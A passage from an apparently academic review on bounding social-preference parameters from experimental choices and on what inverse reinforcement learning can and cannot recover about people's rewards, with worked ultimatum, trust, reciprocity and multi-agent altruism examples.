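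The average sigma is lowest, at −0.07, if 49% of people have a sigma of 1/15, 20% have 0 and 31% have −1/3. It is highest, at 0.26, if the same groups have 1/2, 1/15 and 0. We therefore cannot tell from the choices whether people on average care about the welfare of richer people. Both of Charness and Rabin's regression estimates of sigma lie in this interval. The regressions produce single numbers partly because they assume that everyone has the same preferences.

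*Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) computes such bounds with linear programs, which find the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest across all preference distributions that reproduce the observed choice shares. With r observed shares, a population with at most r + 2 types can attain any value in the interval, so five types are enough here. The paper also warns against approximating the possible preferences by a finite grid, because this can narrow the interval artificially. If the researcher allowed only multiples of 0.1 for sigma, the interval would shrink from [−0.07, 0.26] to [−0.04, 0.24].

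### Investing with unknown beliefs

In strategic games, the set must allow for players' beliefs about each other, because choices do not reveal those beliefs. Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2010), in *Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions About Beliefs*, show how to allow for them in a simplified investment game. They gave $6 each to 38 senders and 38 responders in Arizona. Each sender could keep the $6 or invest all of it. If the sender invested, the experimenters doubled the $6, so the responder held $18. Responders could return any part of what they held, whether or not the sender had invested. Twenty-four senders invested.

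In the model, keeping the money is worth h × (6 + amount returned) and investing is worth h × (amount returned) + g. The income weight h measures how much senders care about money. The social term g covers altruism, a concern for the total payoff and any similar reason to invest. (Bellemare and colleagues call it theta, but it is unrelated to the theta in Charness and Rabin's model.) With standard normal noise, the probability of investing is

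Φ(h × D + g),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and D is the amount of money that the sender expects to gain by investing. Since 63% of senders invested, and Φ(0.336) is about 0.63, a sender with average beliefs would have h × D + g of roughly 0.336. The bounds on g follow from the possible values of D.

1. If senders may hold any belief that the rules allow, D lies between −12 and 12. The lowest value applies to a sender who expects nothing back after investing and $6 after keeping the money. The highest applies to one who expects $18 after investing and nothing otherwise. So g lies between 0.336 − 12 × h and 0.336 + 12 × h.
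2. If senders expect to get back at least as much after investing as after keeping the money, D is at least −6. This lowers the upper bound to 0.336 + 6 × h.
3. If senders have correct beliefs, D is the actual average gain. Responders returned $3.66 on average after an investment and $0.26 otherwise, so D = 3.66 − 0.26 − 6 = −2.60 and g = 0.336 + 2.6 × h.

The study's text gives the two average returns in the opposite order, apparently by mistake. With that order, D would be −9.40 and g would be 1.44 at the study's estimate of h, but the study describes its estimate of g, 0.569, as close to the value under correct beliefs. That order also implies that senders earned about $3.72 on average, while the order used here implies $4.62. They actually earned $4.92, excluding a $5 show-up fee.

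With an income weight of 0.1, the bounds are:

| Assumption about beliefs | Lowest g | Highest g |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the rules allow | −0.86 | 1.54 |
| Investing does not reduce the expected return | −0.86 | 0.94 |
| Correct beliefs | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under the first two assumptions, senders might have no social preferences and have invested because they expected a profit. Only the assumption of correct beliefs implies a positive g at every income weight, since most senders then chose an investment they knew would lose $2.60 on average. Even this assumption does not identify h and g separately, because everyone has the same D, so a whole line of combinations of h and g fits the data.

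Differences between senders' beliefs can narrow the set to a single point. On average, senders who invested put the probability of getting nothing back after investing at 25%, compared with 48% among those who kept the money. Using these stated beliefs, Bellemare and colleagues estimated the income weight h at 0.117 and g at 0.569, with standard errors of 0.065 and 0.241. At that value of h, g lies between −1.07 and 1.74 under the first assumption and between −1.07 and 1.04 under the second, and equals 0.64 under the third.

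Bellemare and colleagues see the agreement between the estimate and the bounds as support for asking people about their beliefs without paying for accuracy. This is weak support, because the estimate could hardly have fallen outside the bounds. The first set allows for all possible beliefs, and every sender's stated beliefs satisfied the second assumption.

### Reciprocity and its reference point

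Models of reciprocity also depend on what people think others expected of them. *Measuring Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information about Beliefs* (Bellemare and Sebald, 2019) derives bounds for a Danish internet panel. In the first game, another player passed up payoffs of (45, 30) kroner and let the decider choose between (30, 210) and (60, 150). Of the 467 deciders, 48% chose the selfish option, which gave them 210 kroner.

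Another 200 similar games provided a separate measure of noise. The decider could not affect the other player's payoff in these games, so reciprocity had no role. In them, 48% of people would choose an option that paid about 4 kroner less than the alternative. The selfish option in the first game paid 60 kroner more, so reciprocity must have been worth about 64 kroner to the average decider.

In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, as Bellemare and Sebald apply it, that value, 64, is the strength of reciprocity times twice the other player's perceived kindness times the 30 kroner at stake for that player. Kindness is the amount the decider thinks the other player expected them to take, which is between 150 and 210 kroner, minus an equitable payoff. The equitable payoff is halfway between that amount and the 30 kroner the decider would otherwise have received, so kindness is between 60 and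 90. The strength of reciprocity is then between 64/(2 × 90 × 30) = 0.012 and 64/(2 × 60 × 30) = 0.018.

This set is narrow for a calculation that uses no data on beliefs, but it depends on putting the equitable payoff exactly halfway between the two amounts. If that payoff could lie anywhere between them, kindness could be anything from 0 to 180, and the strength of reciprocity could be any number above 0.006. Bellemare and Sebald conclude that researchers should put more effort into learning what people regard as equitable than into measuring their beliefs about beliefs.

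### Sets that span several models

A researcher who is unsure of both the model and its parameters can list every combination of model and parameter values that fits the data. For a responder who refuses $2 out of $10 and accepts $3, the list includes a range of values for alpha under inequity aversion, for b under quadratic ERC and for theta − sigma under Charness and Rabin's model. Alpha and b measure different things, so averaging them makes no sense, but the researcher can compare what each combination predicts for a new choice, as IRL researchers do with sets of reward functions.

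Suppose this responder also chooses (800, 200) over (0, 0) when nobody has made an offer. Inequity aversion then fits only if alpha is exactly 1/3, and quadratic ERC only if b is exactly 22.2. At these values the responder is indifferent in both choices. Charness and Rabin's model still fits with a wide range of parameters, and so does Levine's, provided the responder thinks worse of a stingy proposer than of a stranger.

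The range of parameters consistent with the data depends on which motives the researcher includes in the model. With inequity aversion alone, the original two ultimatum choices put alpha between 0.33 and 0.75. Adding a moral concern, kappa, that can range from 0 to 0.5 would widen the range of alpha to between 0.17 and 0.75. The data on the responder are the same in both cases, but the first range is too narrow if people do have such a concern.

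Members of the set may also recommend different actions, and choosing between those actions requires a decision rule as well as data.

### Confidence regions for sets

The bounds so far are calculated as if the observed shares were exact. In the sample, 24 of 38 senders invested, but the share in the wider population could easily be 50% or 75%, so the bounds on g are uncertain too.

A confidence region can be designed to cover the whole identified set or only the true value within it. With an income weight of 0.1 and the second assumption about beliefs, the estimated set for g runs from −0.86 to 0.94. An approximate 95% region for the whole set runs from −1.25 to 1.39. A region that covers any given value in the set with 95% probability is a little narrower, from −1.19 to 1.31, because the true value cannot be at both ends of the set, so sampling error can exclude it on only one side.

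Guido Imbens and Charles Manski proposed the narrower kind of region in 2004 because there is often just one true value. Molinari cautions that someone who wants a decision to be safe for every value in the set may need a region that covers the whole set, and that the one-sided calculation fails when the set is very narrow. If the income weight were zero, the set would be a single point. Sampling error could then exclude it from either side, so the nominal 95% region would cover it only 90% of the time.

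Reporting the estimated set alongside the confidence region shows how much a larger sample would help. For all the deciders in Bellemare and Sebald's first game, the set runs from 0.012 to 0.018 and the region from 0.011 to 0.019, so a larger sample would hardly narrow the region. For those who said they were repaying kindness, the set runs from 0.019 to 0.028 and the region from 0.008 to 0.038, so most of the region's width comes from sampling error.

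Bayesian methods also need care, because data cannot revise a prior within the identified set. If a researcher initially considers every sigma between −1/3 and 1/15 equally likely, the probability that sigma is positive is 1/6. It remains 1/6 even after the respondent repeats the first two choices a million times without error, since every sigma in the interval predicts them equally well. Molinari describes one remedy, which is to use every prior consistent with the set and report the range of conclusions.

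### Narrow sets that are wrong

A wrong assumption can make a set look more precise than it should. The respondent who accepted (800, 200) when nobody had made an offer refused the same division from a proposer. If a researcher assumes that theta is zero, these two choices imply that sigma is exactly −1/3. The set contains only one value because the model barely fits the choices. If the refused offer had been $2.10 instead of $2, no value of sigma would have fit.

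If the respondent's true sigma is 0.05 and their true theta is 0.5, they would choose (750, 400) over (400, 400), but the researcher would expect them to choose (400, 400).

An empty set means that at least one assumption is false, but some false assumptions never produce an empty set. For example, the first two choices allow any sigma from −1/3 to 1/15, so a researcher who assumes that sigma is zero gets a single value that is consistent with those choices whether or not the assumption is true.

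Researchers can also miss a contradiction by using only part of the data. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (Kédagni, Li and Mourifié, 2020) shows that when the data refute a model, two analysts who each use some of its implications can reach precise but incompatible conclusions. Suppose a person chooses (400, 400) over (0, 800) as a dictator, and also takes (800, 200) over (0, 0), with their own payoff listed second. Under inequity aversion, the first choice requires a beta of at least 0.5 and the second an alpha of at most 1/3. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that alpha is at least as large as beta. An analyst who uses only the first choice therefore concludes that alpha is at least 0.5, while one who uses only the second concludes that it is between 0 and 1/3, and neither discovers that the data refute the model.

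Kédagni and colleagues recommend finding every smallest change that makes the model fit again, and taking the union of the resulting sets. Here there are three such changes:

| Assumption dropped | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha is at least as large as beta | 0 to 1/3 | 0.5 to 1 |
| The choice of (800, 200) reflects the person's preferences | At least 0.5 | 0.5 to 1, and no more than alpha |
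| The choice of (400, 400) reflects the person's preferences | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to alpha |

A positive beta is compatible with all three, but an alpha of at least 0.5 is compatible only with the second. Outside evidence can help to choose among them. In the four-game experiment by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 38% of people had a beta larger than their alpha, which is a good reason to consider dropping the first assumption.

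The Danish data contain a conflict of this kind. Bellemare and Sebald ran two more games in which the generous option gave the other player 90 or 120 kroner instead of 60. Under the assumption that the equitable payoff is halfway, the strength of reciprocity was between 0.006 and 0.009 in the second game and between 0.004 and 0.007 in the third. Neither range overlaps the 0.012 to 0.018 from the first game, so no single value fits all three. They suggest that reciprocity counts for less, relative to money, when people can do more good. But the halfway assumption could also be wrong. Without it, any strength above 0.006 is consistent with all three games.

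A nonempty set of parameters can still come from the wrong model. Bellemare and Sebald also fitted a model of guilt, in which people dislike letting others down. Under this model, data from the first game implied that deciders would pay at least 2.14 kroner to spare the other player 1 krone of disappointment. The researchers doubted the model because this amount was implausibly high and only about 3% of deciders named guilt as their motive.

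Some newer methods are designed to allow for misspecified models. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) replaces the identified set with a pseudo-true set, which remains meaningful when the model is wrong. This set does not depend on which of the model's inequalities the researcher uses, so two analysts with the same model and data would not reach incompatible conclusions because they chose different inequalities. But if the model is wrong, the pseudo-true values describe only its closest fit.

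## What inverse reinforcement learning can and cannot recover

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same identification problems as the economics of social preferences. It has further ones because it also deals with sequences of decisions, in which one choice affects the situations a person faces later.

### The inference problem

IRL researchers usually describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to moving from state s to state s' by action a, and a discount factor gamma reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

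For a responder in the ultimatum game, the proposer is part of the environment. Each offer is a starting state, the responder can accept or refuse, and either action ends the game. The reward for each action is the utility it produces. In longer games, the value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the logit choice rule uses these values in place of utilities.

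Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a policy, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. IRL researchers use the term "behavioural model" for the assumed rule by which rewards produce policies, such as the logit rule or exact optimality.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) describes the remaining ambiguity as a partition of reward functions. Two reward functions belong to the same group if they are observationally equivalent, which here means that the behavioural model produces the same policy from both. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group implies the same answer to the question the machine has to settle, such as whether to accept an offer.

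### Constants and shaping

An inequity-averse responder with an alpha of 0.5 accepts and refuses the same offers as a punisher who does not mind being behind but gets 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from refusing for each dollar the offer would leave them behind.

| Offer | Inequity-averse: accept, refuse | Punisher: accept, refuse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | −1, 0 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| $4 | 3, 0 | 4, 1 | 1 |

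The punisher's rewards equal the inequity-averse responder's plus an amount that depends on the offer but not on the response. Adding it leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This is an example of potential shaping, which changes a reward function as follows:

new R(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + gamma × Φ(s') − Φ(s).

Here Φ assigns a number to each state and is zero once the game ends. In the table, Φ is −3 for the $2 offer and −1 for the $4 offer. In a longer game, the added terms cancel between steps, so the total changes by an amount that depends only on the starting state.

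A machine can answer $2 and $4 offers for this person without identifying the right reward function. But suppose it could instead move the person from a proposer who offers $2 to one who offers $4, and the move itself reduced utility by 2 units. The inequity-averse responder would gain 3 units before that reduction, because their best outcome rises from 0 to 3. The punisher would gain only 1, because theirs rises from 3 to 4. The machine should therefore make the move only if the person is inequity-averse, but the responses to offers do not show which type the person is.

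Comparisons between whole episodes would distinguish the inequity-averse responder from the punisher. A researcher could ask whether the person would rather receive a $2 offer and refuse it or receive a $4 offer and accept it. With lambda = 1, the inequity-averse responder picks the $4 episode 95% of the time and the punisher picks it 73% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind leave shaping undetected only when Φ is the same in every starting state, which rules out the shaping in the table. They also show that noisy comparisons can be more informative than noiseless ones, because the frequency of each answer shows how strongly the person prefers one episode. This advantage depends on the noise following the logit rule.

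### Preferences or mistakes

The behavioural model itself may be unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into actions and contains all the person's biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Consider a responder who always refuses $2 and accepts $5:

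| What the responder wants | How the responder chooses |
|---|---|
| Not to be behind, with alpha above 1/3 | Picks the best option |
| Only money | Loses their temper at low offers and refuses against their own interest |
| Nothing in particular | Refuses low offers out of habit |
| The exact opposite of the inequity-averse responder | Always picks the worst option |

Observing the responder in more games would not help, because each explanation can be extended to cover the new behaviour.

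Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not solve this problem if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner minimise instead of maximise takes only a little extra code, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a person's preferences from their exact opposite. An explanation in which people are rewarded for doing whatever they do is also very simple. The explanation that most people would find sensible is probably more complex, since it has to specify when the responder makes mistakes and how large those mistakes are.

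That last step is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language. But the problem of opposite preferences does not depend on the conjecture. It could also cause harm, because a machine that inferred the opposite of a person's preferences would seek out the outcomes the person most wants to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. The logit rule with a positive lambda is one such assumption, and it rules out the planner that always picks the worst option. A researcher could instead ask people whether they regret refusing, but people's judgements about their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

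### Noise and a 30% refusal rate

The logit rule still leaves room for noise to look like a preference. Suppose responders refuse (8, 2) 30% of the time. The log odds of accepting are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so

lambda × (2 − 6 × alpha) = 0.85.

If lambda is 1, alpha is 0.19. If lambda is 0.5, alpha is 0.05. A selfish responder with a lambda of about 0.42 also fits. Their refusal rates differ at other offers:

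| Offer out of $10 | Alpha 0.19, lambda 1 | Alpha 0.05, lambda 0.5 | Alpha 0, lambda 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 63% | 43% | 40% |
| $2 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| $3 | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| $4 | 3% | 12% | 16% |
| $5 | 0.7% | 8% | 11% |

When the offer is $5, nobody is behind, so alpha has no effect and the refusal rate depends only on lambda. Once researchers know lambda, they can estimate alpha from responses to the $2 offer. A few dozen responses to $5 offers would usually be enough to distinguish a lambda of 1 from one of 0.42, but distinguishing 0.5 from 0.42 would take about 700.

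In the mini-ultimatum experiments, none of the 45 responders refused (5, 5). With a lambda of 0.42, about five would have refused, so those responders probably chose more precisely than that value implies.

This method assumes that lambda is the same for every offer. A selfish responder with a lambda of 0.42 for $2 offers and 1 for $5 offers would refuse them 30% and 0.7% of the time, the same rates as the responder with an alpha of 0.19. People may answer equal offers more carefully, or find them easier to judge. Researchers could test this by adding more offer sizes, but only if they restrict how lambda varies. If lambda can take any value at each offer, a model of a selfish responder can fit every set of refusal rates below 50%.

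### Alternatives missing from the state

A reward function can depend only on what the state includes. If researchers record only the offer, responders offered (8, 2) are in the same state in all four mini-ultimatum games, and a policy has only one refusal rate for that state. Across the four games, responders refused (8, 2) in 44 of 180 decisions, or 24%. No reward function defined on that state can produce both the 44% refusal rate when the alternative was (5, 5) and the 9% rate when it was (10, 0).

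Adding the rejected alternative to the state solves this problem. With lambda = 1 and identical responders, the reward for accepting (8, 2) must exceed the reward for refusing by the following amounts:

| Alternative to (8, 2) | Reward for accepting minus reward for refusing |
|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 0.22 |
| (2, 8) | 1.01 |
| No alternative | 1.53 |
| (10, 0) | 2.33 |

But this reward function has a separate number for each game, so it could fit any four refusal rates and cannot predict the rate in a fifth game where the alternative is (6, 4). To make predictions, researchers need a theory that links the games, such as a definition of misbehaviour and a value of theta. If reciprocity also depends on what responders think proposers expected, the state has to include that belief, which researchers cannot observe directly.

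Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a standard reward function typically cannot express tasks that judge an agent by what it could have done as well as what it did. One such task is to always be able to return to the starting point. Their theorem is about the agent's own options, so it does not directly apply to a responder who cares about the proposer's options. The proposer has already rejected the alternative by the time the responder chooses, so a richer state can record it.

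Another of their theorems concerns fairness over time. When an objective combines several rewards, a single reward function can reproduce its ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of those rewards does too. Suppose a machine gives $1 a day to one of two people, and each person's income is a separate reward. Someone who cares about the lower of the two totals would want it to alternate between them, so who should get today's dollar depends on who got yesterday's. But a weighted sum is highest when every dollar goes to the person with the larger weight, or, if the weights are equal, is the same however the dollars are divided. IRL could learn this concern for the lower total only if the state also recorded the running totals, so that the reward could be the increase in the lower total.

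### Situations missing from the data

Even with a complete state description, people may never face some states. Skalse and colleagues prove that logit behaviour does not restrict the rewards for transitions that people cannot reach. If proposers never offer more than half, for example, responders never have to decide whether to accept being ahead, so their choices contain no information about beta. Any estimate of beta from these data would come from assumptions about the utility function, such as that beta cannot exceed alpha.

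A problem can also arise when the outcomes are familiar but their probabilities change. Suppose two people choose between (1, 1) and a coin toss that produces either (8, 2) or (2, 8).

| | Alpha 0.5, beta 0.25 | Alpha 0.08, beta 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of (8, 2) | −1 | 1.5 |
| Utility of (2, 8) | 6.5 | 4 |
| Average with a 50% chance of each | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Average with an 80% chance of (8, 2) | 0.5 | 2 |

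The sure option, (1, 1), is worth 1 to both people, so they choose the coin toss equally often. If the chance of (8, 2) rises to 80%, the more envious person should take the sure option and the other should still take the gamble. An algorithm trained only on choices about fair coin tosses could not determine which option to recommend to each person.

Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, the expected reward that IRL has learned could be almost anything. This is a worst-case result for reward functions of any form that can depend on the next state. The Fehr-Schmidt formula narrows the possibilities considerably, but both people in the example fit it and still need different advice.

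Seeing both gambles would resolve the ambiguity, because the two averages give two equations for the two unknown utilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a general proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments identifies their rewards up to a constant if the transition probabilities differ enough.

### When the behavioural model is wrong

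Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far people can depart from the assumed behavioural model before IRL infers the wrong rewards. They judge the inferred rewards by two standards, both applied in the environment that produced the data. The stricter standard requires the rewards to rank every policy correctly, and the weaker one requires only that they identify the best policies.

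| Assumed model | Errors that leave the full ranking correct | Errors that leave the best policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logit rule | A wrong lambda | Any departure in which people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Exact optimality | None | None |

The theorem about a wrong lambda allows the reward function to take any form, so halving lambda doubles every inferred reward difference and leaves the rankings unchanged. The Fehr-Schmidt function fixes the value of one's own dollar at 1, so alpha has to change instead. This is why changing lambda from 1 to 0.5 in the 30% example reduced alpha from 0.19 to 0.05. The change affects predictions about new offers, because someone with an alpha of 0.19 should refuse $1 out of $10, while someone with an alpha of 0.05 should accept it.

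Assuming that people choose optimally can exclude their true preferences, because people make mistakes. Someone who never makes mistakes and refuses $2 in 30% of cases must be indifferent between accepting and refusing, so their alpha must be exactly 1/3. If the person actually follows the logit rule with an alpha of 0.19, IRL rules out the true value. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) gives a similar example of a ship's captain who prefers port A but sails to port B because the route to A leaves no room for error. Standard IRL excludes the captain's true rewards, since a captain with those rewards who never made mistakes would have sailed to A.

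None of the standard models is robust to even a small error in the transition function. In social games, players' mistaken beliefs about other people can therefore distort the inferred preferences. In Bellemare and colleagues' Dutch study, for example, assuming that proposers had correct beliefs made them look much more selfish than they were.

A wrong assumption about how people value the future causes similar problems. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider someone who divides a reward t days away by 1 + t. Joining a gym has a reward of −1 today, exercising tomorrow has a reward of −16, and the benefits the day after are worth 30. Today the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. The next day, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they stay at home. Someone with the same rewards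 for pledging and making a gift would make the pledge and then break it. IRL generally cannot recover enough about such people's rewards to identify the optimal policy, even if it models their discounting correctly.

Small errors in the observed policy can also produce large errors in the inferred rewards. With lambda = 1, someone with an alpha of 0.33 refuses $2 in 49.5% of cases and someone with 0.34 refuses it in 51%, but they rank accepting and refusing in opposite orders. In a single choice like this, mistaking one person for the other matters little because both are nearly indifferent. Skalse and Abate note that their proof also relies on rewards close to complete indifference, which they consider unlikely in practice.

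### Payoffs behind an equilibrium

Researchers who observe both players in a game can look for payoffs that explain both players' behaviour at once. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies how many observations it takes to estimate the set of all payoffs for which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. This set always includes the case where every payoff is zero, since indifferent players have no reason to change strategy.

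Suppose two people always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, each choosing (4, 4) over (0, 6). Under inequity aversion, each person's beta must be at least 1/3. Their alphas could be anything, because neither person has a chance to respond to a defection.

A tiny change in behaviour can also change the set abruptly. A responder who never makes mistakes and always accepts $2 could have any alpha from 0 to 1/3. If the same responder instead refuses one time in a million, they must be indifferent, so alpha is exactly 1/3. No realistic sample would distinguish these two cases. Barbara and colleagues use the same kind of example to prove that no finite number of observations is always enough.

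One remedy is to assume that players use each action either never or with at least some minimum probability. Halving the permitted error in the estimated set then takes roughly four times as many observations. Another is to allow players small losses from choosing badly. If a responder who refuses $2 30% of the time can lose up to 30 cents on average, alpha lies between 0.17 and 0.40. That range includes the 0.19 that exact optimality ruled out. A smaller allowance gives a narrower range but generally requires more data.

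### The same formula in economics

Economists have studied sequences of choices since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' standard model and a leading form of IRL give the same logit formula, so both fields face the same identification problem.

Economists often solve this problem with an anchor, which means they assume they know the reward for one action in every state. In the ultimatum game, a natural anchor is that refusing is worth zero, because nobody gets anything. This is right for the inequity-averse responder but wrong for the punisher, to whom refusing a $2 offer is worth 3. The model would fit the punisher's responses perfectly but still be a poor guide to whether to pay for a more generous proposer.

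Some IRL methods make a comparable assumption. Adversarial IRL, which trains a network to tell real from simulated behaviour, can recover rewards that carry over to new environments if transitions are deterministic and rewards depend only on the state. If the state records only the final payoffs, the second condition implies that (0, 0) is worth the same however it came about, which is the central assumption of every distributional model.

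Rawat and Rust point out that the assumptions need not affect every prediction, since some predictions are the same under all the rewards that fit the data. This is true of predictions about the machine that answers only $2 and $4 offers.

The two fields also interpret the noise differently. In the economic model, people always choose what they prefer at that moment, and their choices look random because researchers cannot see everything that affects those choices. IRL models treat the randomness either as error or as a preference for varying one's choices. The interpretation determines what a helpful machine should do for someone who refuses $2 in 30% of cases. If the refusals are mistakes, the machine should always accept on the person's behalf. If they reflect real changes in what the person wants, always accepting would go against the person's wishes in those cases.

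Repeating the offer a minute later might help distinguish a bad mood from a slip of attention, because the mood would probably last longer. But the standard economic model assumes that unseen influences are independent from one decision to the next, so researchers would have to relax that assumption before the model could use this evidence.

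## Inverse reinforcement learning applied to social behaviour

A cook who passes an onion to a colleague may care about the colleague or may simply not mind giving up the onion. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use IRL to separate these explanations. In their model, people have intrinsic rewards, which describe what they want for themselves, and an altruism weight w:

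reward = own intrinsic reward + w × (average intrinsic reward of the others in the group).

A selfish person has w = 0, and a negative w means the person wants to harm others. (Villin and Dimitrakakis write the weight as lambda, which is unrelated to the precision parameter in the logit rule.) If intrinsic rewards are simply money, dividing the two-person formula by 1 + w gives Charness and Rabin's function with sigma = rho = w/(1 + w). A w of 0.25 therefore corresponds to a welfare weight of 0.2, whether the person is ahead or behind.

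The model also assumes that people know each other's intrinsic rewards, have the same w towards everyone, and follow the logit rule with correct beliefs about how others behave.

### Why one group is not enough

Suppose Ann shares a kitchen with Ben and can keep an onion or pass it to him. Passing it changes her own intrinsic reward by d and raises Ben's by 4, so she gains d + 4 × w, where w is the weight she puts on Ben's reward. If she passes it half the time, the logit rule implies that d + 4 × w = 0. Watching more shifts with Ben would not show whether she is selfish and indifferent to passing the onion (w = 0, d = 0), altruistic and giving up something she wants (w = 0.25, d = −1), or spiteful but happy to pass things (w = −0.25, d = 1).

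Now suppose Ann also works with Carl, to whom an onion is worth only 1. If lambda = 1 and she passes him an onion 32% of the time, then d + w = −0.75. Together, the two equations give w = 0.25 and d = −1.

To make this calculation, a researcher has to know what an onion is worth to Ben and Carl. The researcher has to infer that from their behaviour, which also depends on their own altruism. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore require that the researcher observe each person in two different groups. In two-player games, three people are enough if the researcher observes all three pairs.

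The partners must also behave differently enough. A new partner changes where each of Ann's actions is likely to lead. For each action, let T be the matrix of transition probabilities when she plays with Ben and T' the matrix when she plays with Carl. The researcher places I − gamma × T beside I − gamma × T', where I is the identity matrix and gamma the discount factor, and stacks the results for all actions. With 100 states, the stacked matrix has 200 columns, and its rank (the number of independent columns) must be 199. Ann's behaviour with both partners then stays the same only if any change to the state values adds the same constant to every state.

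Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if this condition holds for everyone, the observations identify each w exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the researcher knows the precision of people's choices. It also implicitly assumes that partners' rewards vary between states, because concern for someone whose reward never changes would not affect behaviour.

The ultimatum game fails the rank condition. A new proposer may make different offers, but the responder's answer still ends the game, so accepting or refusing a given offer leads to the same outcome as before.

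### Tests on simulated players

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. They simulated four players, who can form four different groups of three, and kept the total amount of data the same whether it came from one group or all four. Their main method first estimates how the players behave, then looks for rewards that make this behaviour close to a logit response. The alternative fits the rewards directly, assuming the players are exactly in equilibrium. In the table, an error of 1 is what random guessing would produce.

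| Method | Error in w, four groups | Error in w, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour first, then rewards | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Rewards directly | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Observing multiple groups made a large difference to the main method but a small one to the alternative. Since one group's behaviour leaves the rewards ambiguous, the alternative's low error probably comes partly from its prior, the assumptions about likely rewards that it starts with. In other tests, estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses when the prior was nearly flat. The algorithms need a prior in practice, even though the theorem doesn't require one.

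The cooking task shows how entangled estimates can keep an AI partner from helping as intended. Three simulated chefs, all slightly antisocial, worked in pairs. One wanted to deliver soup, one wanted to cook it, and one wanted to do both. Villin and Dimitrakakis estimated the chefs' rewards, then replaced one chef with an AI partner that pursued its own estimated reward plus a chosen weight on its colleague's. With data from all three pairs, raising this weight reliably helped the colleague. An existing method, which learned from only one pair, produced partners that helped no more, and sometimes less, as the weight rose. Villin and Dimitrakakis's own method was also less accurate with only one pair, as the error in the colleague's resulting welfare rose from 0.025 to 0.330.

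This can happen because a kind partner needs to know what its colleague wants. Suppose a chef blocks the cooking pot out of spite. If the estimates treat blocking as something the chef enjoys for its own sake, an AI with a higher altruism weight will make blocking easier.

In all these experiments, the researchers simulated players using the same model they then fitted. The results show that the algorithm can recover w when the model is true, but they are not evidence that people behave as the model assumes.

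### Fairness that looks like altruism

Real people may depart from the model in ways that would make the method's estimates misleading. Someone with alpha = 0.5 and beta = 0.25 behaves as if w were −1/3 when behind and 1/3 when ahead. A single w fitted to both situations could be near zero, which would make an inequity-averse person look selfish.

A richer state description might not help. If the state records what both people have earned, the intrinsic reward can include a penalty for unequal earnings. The method could then correctly predict everything this person does and still estimate w as zero, because it would count their concern for fairness as a personal taste.

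Reciprocity is a problem because the method assumes that w is the same towards everyone. Ann's behaviour would also make sense if an onion were worth 4 to both colleagues but Carl's unkindness had reduced her weight on him from 0.25 to about 0.06. The model rules this out. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that future work let altruism depend on past actions.

People may also misjudge what others want. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, point out that people cannot see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. They trained simulated agents to judge others' outcomes by what the agents themselves would have earned in the same position. A human cook who did this might help a colleague deliver soup when the colleague only wanted to cook. A method that assumed the cook knew what the colleague wanted would probably underestimate the cook's altruism.

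### Switching intentions in public goods games

In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) applied IRL to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people, pooled from published public goods experiments lasting 7 to 30 rounds. Social preferences can explain why people contribute in the first round, but the researchers wanted to explain why contributions then fluctuate so much. Earlier studies had left roughly a fifth to a third of participants in categories such as "confused" or "other".

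The first step was to cluster people by how their contributions, and the average contributions of the rest of their group, changed over time. The similarity measure can stretch or compress time, so someone who stops contributing in round 3 can be in the same cluster as someone who stops in round 8. This produced six clusters, including steady free riders and steady cooperators.

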